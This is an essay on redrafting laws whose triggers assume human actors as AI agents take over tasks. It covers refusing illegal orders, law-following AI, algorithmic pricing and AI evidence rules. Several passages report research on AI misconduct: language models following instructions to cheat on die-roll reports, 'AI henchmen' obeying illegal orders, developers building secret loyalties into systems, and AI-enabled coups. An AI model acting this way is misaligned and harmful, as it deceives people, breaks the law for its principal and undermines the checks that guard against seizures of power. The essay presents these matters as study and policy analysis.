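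However, the need to reassure people gave the government more reason to write its arguments down, in an opinion that others could then demand to see. Members of Congress read it in November 2025, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups sued for its release. On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer gave the government two weeks to hand it over for private review (Klasfeld, *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*, 2026). He found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026).

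### How often people refuse

Most people don't refuse, even when refusing is safe. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews from the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942. Before the shooting, the commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. Browning estimates that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot continued until the end.

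Refusal seems to spread, though. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were a machine's strongest electric shocks. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, only four of 40 went that far.

A refusal can matter even when somebody else carries out the order. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. The departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

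Software has so far been more obedient than people in at least one kind of test. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had human agents and language models report die rolls for someone who earned more for higher numbers. The models were far more likely than the people to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating, and newer models may behave differently, so the result applies to those systems as they were set up and does not establish a permanent limit.

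### The proposal for AI agents with legal duties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want designers to build AI agents that are loyal but refuse illegal instructions. They want governments to use these "law-following" agents instead of "AI henchmen", which serve the person in charge and break the law whenever that helps. Anyone deploying an agent in a sensitive government role would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. The agent's duty to obey would be strongest for the constitution and the core of criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods cannot guarantee such behaviour.

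The proposal also requires a change in the law, because only persons currently have legal duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) says that telling an AI system to follow the law is now a bit like telling cows to follow it. Legislators could instead ask whether an AI system's act would be illegal if a human did it, as California and New York do in their laws on advanced models. O'Keefe would rather give agents actual duties, though not necessarily rights. An agent may deal with hundreds of people at once or delegate work to copies of itself, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same.

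O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it is enough to make an agent's principal, meaning its developer, deployer or user, liable for what the agent does, though they do not object to such liability. A henchman would then avoid only the offences likely to harm its principal more than they help it. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws. Many people obey the law because they respect it or fear being punished themselves, but a henchman has neither motive. In government, the principal may also have little reason to fear liability, because immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits.

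They illustrate this with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it under the statute, which covers only a "person". The prisoner also cannot recover damages from the medical staff, who believed the note, or from the state, which has immunity, and so gets nothing. This assumes the prisoner cannot sue the official who put the agent in charge. Such a suit would be difficult because the prisoner would have to prove that the official was personally at fault, but it might succeed if the official had ignored earlier warnings.

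The larger worry is dictatorship. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials, and O'Keefe and colleagues regard their imperfect loyalty as an important safeguard. Some historical evidence supports this. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of those forces may have defected because the campaign was already winning.

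In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to the leader. They add that developers could build in secret loyalties that a government might not discover. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, warns of both a despotic state and a state too weak to control private groups that use advanced AI. The second danger is a reason for governments to use some AI. No one has yet seized a country this way, so these arguments are about what could happen.

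### The case for putting the duties on deployers

One reply is that the law should place the duties on the deployer. A prison sentence has no effect on software, and officials could blame the agent for something they started. A legislature could also, more simply, let people sue the state for what its systems do. That would compensate the prisoner for the lost eyesight without anyone having to decide what it means for a machine to have a duty.

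This reply works well for a prison or a welfare office, but less well for a president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Just Security points out that the ruling does not protect the subordinates who carry them out. The president can pardon those subordinates for federal crimes, and Executive Functions expects Trump to pardon hundreds or even thousands of people before leaving office. But subordinates can't be sure of a pardon until they receive it, so the risk of prosecution can still deter them. If machines replaced most of these subordinates, there would be very few people for criminal law to deter.

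### Who decides what the law is

An AI agent that refuses illegal orders needs a way to tell which orders are illegal. The Justice Department says the orders for the boat strikes were lawful, while many experts call the killings murder. An executive order makes the legal views of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch, and an agent that accepted those views would have fired on the boats.

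O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict what a court would decide, but they acknowledge that many legal questions about the executive branch never reach a court. An agent could instead rely on its own reading of the law, but it would then be overruling an elected government because of training that a private company may have designed. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject the president's interpretation, since the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

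People who refuse can be wrong about the law too, but a court can deal with them. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage. A federal judge jailed her for five days for contempt, and her deputies began issuing the licences. A soldier who refuses an order risks a court-martial, at which a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. That risk discourages careless refusals. Software faces no such risk, so somebody else would have to bring the dispute to court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges, so that no single judge could change how every AI agent behaves.

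Agents built on the same model may also all reach the same answer. If they all refuse, a leader cannot do as Nixon did and move on to the next one. But if the model is wrong, or the leader has had it altered, they may all comply. The naval handbook requires reporting as well as refusing. If the town's program refused to evict the editor but told nobody, the mayor could try a different program, and the council would never hear about the first attempt.

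## Ways to redraft the triggers

The town council's clearance rule requires an officer who orders a home cleared to file a report. The council could fix the rule by changing a few words. The table shows six redrafting techniques, most of them applied to this rule.

| Technique | Model wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use an effects-based trigger | "When the town clears a home, it must file a report." | It can cover harmless events |
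| Attribute the system's acts to its deployer | "An order from a program counts as an order from the body that uses it." | Somebody has to find the deployer, and nobody has to think about the case |
| Name tools beside people | "If an officer, program or device orders a home cleared, the town must file a report." | Another condition in the law may still require a person |
| Replace a headcount threshold | "This Act covers employers with 15 employees or 500 job applications a year." | The new number may also be a poor measure |
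| Require a real review | "No order takes effect until a named officer has read the file, with enough time and the power to refuse." | It is expensive and hard to verify |
| Add a general clause | "A legal duty that applies when a person does something also applies when an automated system does it." | It revives duties that ought to lapse |

### Starting from the effect

An effects-based trigger depends on what happens to people or property, regardless of who or what causes it. The US Defense Department adopted one in 2016 for personal information about Americans.

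The department's intelligence agencies, which include the National Security Agency (NSA), may keep such information only for certain purposes and periods. Those limits apply once an agency has "collected" it. Under rules dating from 1982, information did not count as collected until an employee had received it for official use and taken some step to use or keep it. The Intercept (2014) found this definition in a staff handbook, which contrasted it with the army dictionary's definition of collection as gathering information. Under the 1982 rules, an agency whose computers had copied a million emails would have collected none of them until an employee received them and took such a step.

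James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, used the word "collect" in much the same way. In March 2013 he told a Senate committee that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. After leaked documents showed that the agency held their phone records in bulk, he told NBC that, to him, collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. He later gave other explanations, but his testimony had given a false impression to anyone who understood "collect" in the ordinary way.

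The 2016 manual moved the trigger to the moment when an agency receives the information, even if nobody looks at it. A Department of Defense fact sheet (2016) described information as collected "upon receipt", and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command called "collected" "a key term that triggers protections". As Poplin (2016) explained in *Pentagon Releases New Procedures for Intelligence Collection*, the agency must then promptly evaluate what it may keep. It has up to five years to do this for most information about people in the United States, and up to 25 years for some information it picks up incidentally about Americans abroad. NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces the manual, so the definition was still in use that year.

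Defense One (2016) reported that privacy advocates complained the clock still started too late. The manual also leaves out information that passes through an agency's computers only for a moment. This exception spares agencies from accounting for all the data that crosses their networks, but a program could now read a message in that moment and keep only a risk score for its sender. An effects-based trigger has to be tied to a chosen event, and software can sometimes achieve much the same result without that event occurring.

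### Attributing the act to the deployer

A similar problem arose in contract law in the 1990s. A contract traditionally needs two parties who intend to be bound, but companies had begun to let their computers reorder stock from suppliers' computers. If a supermarket's program orders 400 crates of oranges from a wholesaler's program, no person agrees to anything when the order is placed.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The supermarket therefore has to pay for the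 oranges. If its program ordered 4,000 crates by mistake, the supermarket would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, because the model law gives a special right to cancel only to individuals who make an error while dealing with somebody else's program and have no chance to correct it.

This wording defines an electronic agent by the absence of human review rather than by any particular technology, so it still fits AI agents more than 25 years later. In their official comments, the drafters anticipated programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

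Attribution suits contracts because the main question is who has to pay. It works less well when a law also relies on someone's attention, which is the problem with deeming provisions for government decisions. Consumer law, for example, requires sellers to disclose important terms on the assumption that a buyer will read them. If a shopper's AI agent accepts a two-year subscription, the shopper may be bound even though only the software received the disclosure. For this reason, Christoph Busch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, wants European consumer law to work for machines as well as people. The same article describes Christina Lee's concern about "shadow principals", developers who might set a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with them. The law would then attribute to the shopper a choice made partly for the developer's benefit.

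The injured person also has to find out whose agent acted. Argentina's government has proposed a law under which "Automated Companies" run by AI agents would be liable with their assets for harm their agents cause. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib support that rule but object that it works only if the victim can identify the company. They propose a public register of such companies and their owners, with a digital key linking each agent to its company. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to work within an authorisation the user can revoke. Regulators avoid much of the difficulty of tracing a system where somebody must register before using it, as with driverless-car companies and the designers of trading algorithms.

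### Naming the software in cartel law

US cartel law depends on an agreement. Three hotel owners break the law if they agree to charge $200 a night, but usually not if each watches the others' prices and decides alone to charge $200, even though guests pay the same.

Pricing software makes the second situation easier to bring about. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in simulated markets. Without communicating with each other, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. Real markets are messier, so the study does not establish how often this happens in practice. Courts still require an agreement that restrains trade. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against guests who complained that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip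 licensed pricing software from the same company. The guests had already dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, and the court held that a hotel's licence to use the software did not itself restrain trade.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines the tool it regulates very broadly. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology, including a computer, software, or other technology", that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The section prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing another person to adopt the recommended price.

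Suppose three hotels rent the same program. If the owners agree to follow it, they break the law, as they would have before 2026. If the vendor forces a reluctant hotel to accept the program's prices, the vendor may be liable without proof that the hotels agreed with each other. Although the law now names the software, it still depends on people agreeing or coercing, so neither ban applies if each hotel freely chooses to follow the recommendations. The section also does not apply if each hotel builds its own program and the three programs learn not to undercut each other, because it covers only shared algorithms. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) presents the bill as a response to firms that coordinate prices "without formal agreements", but confirms that businesses using their own tools are unaffected.

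An earlier draft of the bill would have gone further by prohibiting any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data" (California Legislature, 2025). That provision did not mention an agreement. The bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, said she had revised the bill to avoid disrupting typical business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025).

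The most important practical change may be procedural. A plaintiff must now allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. More cases should therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal records, which may reveal an agreement. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith (2026), in *AB 325 and SB 763*, conclude that the law bans the same conduct as before but lowers the standard for complaints. They expect disputes over whether a discount for following the recommended prices counts as coercion. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a corporation from $1 million to $6 million per violation.

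For war powers, Jensen's amendment adds "capabilities" alongside personnel in the condition that now seems to require soldiers. This is a better use of the technique, because a tool can then meet the condition when no soldier is involved.

### Counting something other than employees

A legislature can measure a firm's size or reach by its revenue, the number of people it affects or the number of decisions it makes. The California Consumer Privacy Act can cover a firm with a single employee, because it applies to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households.

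Under the model wording in the table, discrimination law would still apply to the 14-person invoice firm that received 900 applications for one job. Counting applications would match the harm fairly well, but applicants use AI agents too. If they can apply for hundreds of jobs in an evening, a café looking for one waiter might receive more than 500 applications without becoming any larger or more influential. A threshold could instead be based on the number of people whom software rejects, which would be harder to inflate if each person were counted once.

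A revenue test can also cover the wrong businesses. A petrol station takes in a lot of money but keeps little of it, so the test may cover a struggling family business while missing a free online service with millions of users. Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed threshold. Federal minimum-wage law has covered businesses with annual sales of at least $500,000 since 1990, when that sum was worth more than twice what it is now. Legislators can index the figure to inflation, as California does in its privacy law.

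### Requiring a real review

A rule that requires a named person to review a case should give that person time, information and the power to reverse the result. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which applies in stages, has one of the stricter versions of such a rule. When a system identifies somebody remotely by their face or another physical feature, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities where other law considers the requirement disproportionate.

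Two reviewers are more likely to catch a wrong match if they work separately than if one countersigns the other's work. But the Act sets no minimum time for the review, and both reviewers can still defer to the machine.

A minimum review time would be expensive where there are many cases. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 145 doctors over the same two months. An insurer might reasonably respond by paying more small claims automatically, which would suit patients. The town has 36 automated orders a year, so spending an hour on each would take only 36 hours. The technique therefore works better for a few serious decisions than for many small ones.

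### One clause for many laws

A general clause saves legislators from amending every statute separately. An old example is the federal Dictionary Act, which defines "person" in a statute to include corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. E-SIGN did something similar for the thousands of laws that required writing or a signature. It provides that a contract or signature in most commercial transactions cannot be invalid solely because it is electronic. It excludes some documents where a missed message could be disastrous, such as wills and notices of eviction from a rented home.

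Automation is harder to cover in one clause than paper was. If a clause treated a program's act as a person's for every purpose, a program could give the approvals that wiretap law reserves for named officials. A fully automated refusal of credit might no longer count as "solely" automated, so the applicant would lose the protection of laws such as Article 22. The clause should therefore extend duties to automated acts without letting those acts satisfy a requirement for human involvement.

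Even that version would need exceptions. The rule that a second officer must accompany the first into a condemned building should not apply to a robot. Headcounts would make no sense, since an AI agent might run as 200 copies for an hour and then as none. The clause would also have to name the deployer as the party that owes the duty, unless legislators adopted the proposal to give AI agents legal duties.

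### Proposed Rule 707

A clause limited to one body of law is more manageable. Federal judges have been working on one for evidence law, because the hearsay rule depends on a human speaker. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. But the federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion. In a 2015 case, a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest, on the US side. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because a program had placed it there and no person had made the claim.

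That result is sensible for map coordinates, which a judge can check, but more worrying for conclusions. In an abstract included in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If an expert witness had relied on the software, Rule 702 would require proof that the method was reliable. But the rule does not clearly apply to a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

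The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to machine output that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The judge would require the same proof of reliability as if a human expert had given the opinion. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

The published version covered "machine-generated evidence" and exempted "simple scientific instruments", according to a hearing packet from U.S. Courts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the first phrase, taken literally, includes a computer printout. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Roth's phrase is better because it covers a face match, which is a new conclusion,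 but not a printed bank statement, which repeats what somebody entered.

In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and revised it to cover "artificial intelligence". Under the revision, a party would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The new definition, which comes from a law that Congress passed for 2021, covers systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", which could make the trigger depend on human involvement again. If one AI agent had set another's task, a lawyer could argue that no human defined the second agent's objectives. A judge would probably trace them back to the person who started the first agent, but the drafters could avoid the argument by leaving out "human-defined".

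No version of Rule 707 is in force. The revised text would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) says the committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI evidence.

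Bellin would instead widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, which is a simple way to name the tool beside the person. The officer's testimony about ChatGPT would then be inadmissible unless an exception applied. Bellin considers the hearsay rules surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad, though some exceptions would transfer more easily than others. A company's routine records are fairly reliable partly because the company depends on them, and that can also be true of records made by software. The exception for words blurted out in shock is based on the idea that a shocked person has no time to invent a lie, and this has no obvious equivalent in a program.

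### One inspection rule in three versions

Suppose a statute provides that "an inspector who enters a home must record the reason". The record lets the household and the council find out why an official intruded. Three redrafts might read as follows:

- **Effect version:** "A public body that obtains information about the inside of a home must record the reason."
- **Deployer version:** "When a person, device or program enters a home for a public body, that body must record the reason."
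- **Reviewer version:** "Before a person, device or program enters a home for a public body, a named inspector must read the file, decide whether the entry is justified and record the reason. The inspector must have enough time and the power to refuse."

In the first test, a van on the street uses a thermal camera to look for overcrowded homes. In the second, an AI agent chooses a home and sends in a small robot with a camera, without telling an inspector. In the third, a contractor's system sends robots into homes under an agreement with the town and reports only "pass" or "fail". In the fourth, an inspector approves 40 robot visits in one minute, and software writes all the reasons. The last two rows of the table test harmless events that the law has little reason to cover.

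| Case | Original wording | Effect version | Deployer version | Reviewer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera in the street | Missed | Caught | Missed, because nothing enters | Missed, because nothing enters |
| AI agent with a robot | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught, and the entry is unlawful |
| Contractor's system | Missed | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |
| Nominal human reviewer | Missed | Record required, but the software's reason may be enough | Record required, but the software's reason may be enough | Caught, if logs show that the inspector did not read the files |
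| Tenant emails a photo of damp | Not covered | Wrongly caught | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tenant asks the town to clear a drain, and it sends a robot without a camera | Not covered | Probably not covered | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught, and the tenant has to wait |

The original wording excludes the robots only if read literally, and a sympathetic court might treat them as the inspector's tools. The court would have more trouble applying it to the thermal camera, because nothing has entered the home. The effect version covers the camera but covers the contractor less clearly, since the town could argue that a bare "fail" reveals nothing about the inside of a home. Adding the words "or has somebody else obtain" would answer that argument.

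A council could combine the versions. The effect version would apply generally, except to information an occupant supplies and visits an occupant requests. A named inspector would have to review the file only if the town wanted to enter, or look inside, without the occupant's agreement. This would leave out both harmless cases and reserve the inspector's time for the intrusions people are most likely to resent.

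### Breadth, cost and wording that dates

As business groups told California's legislators, AB 325 defined a pricing algorithm so broadly that it covered any algorithm using "a computational process", but the final law prohibits much less than it defines. Two greengrocers who copy a supermarket's prices into notebooks may be using a common "methodology", but the law allows this unless they agree on prices or coerce someone. The effect version of the inspection rule has no such second condition, so it needs exceptions. It is safer to base these on why an event is harmless, for example because the tenant sent the photo, than on the type of machine.

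The groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, also objected that AB 325 would impose significant costs on every business using pricing software. For other laws, the burden of a redraft depends mostly on the duty it triggers. Logging an automated inspection takes almost no work, because the software can write the entry, while a real review takes somebody's time. A legislature can require the log in every case and the review in a few. However, logging does not restore the limit that officers' working hours once placed on clearances. A council that valued that limit would now have to set one openly, for example by requiring a vote before the town clears more than 40 homes in a year.

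Broad wording usually stays relevant longer than a list of current techniques. An earlier version of AB 325, as the California Assembly summarised it, mentioned "machine learning or other artificial intelligence techniques". The final text refers to "any methodology", which will still cover later techniques that go by other names. Courts can also write wording that becomes outdated. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that federal agents had searched Danny Kyllo's home when they pointed a thermal imager at it from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. But the Court limited its rule to devices "not in general public use", and consumers can now buy thermal cameras that plug into a phone.

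### Leaving the work to the courts

Opponents of redrafting often argue that existing law is enough. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition wrote that "collusion is collusion", whether salespeople or computers carry it out. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant because the expert rules already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. In January 2026, a witness told the committee about searching for cases in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and finding none (U.S. Courts, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already coming in without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, since a search of case law finds few of the trials in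 which nobody objected, and some AI evidence, such as facial recognition, is not generative.

Some judges prefer to proceed case by case. Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, did not plan to issue standing orders on AI, Baker Botts reports. Courts have sometimes managed well without new legislation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this without needing a statute on AI agents.

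Other courts have taken much longer. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search under the Constitution, because federal agents had not entered the suspect's property. The Court did not drop the requirement of physical entry until 1967, so for 39 years the constitutional protection against searches mostly did not apply to wiretaps. Rulemaking is also slow, but three years is short by comparison.

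There are also changes that no court can make. A judge can read "agent" to include software, as Judge Lin did in the Workday case, but cannot read "15 or more employees" to mean 14. Courts can also act only when somebody brings a case, and a family that never learns about the thermal camera outside its home has no reason to sue.
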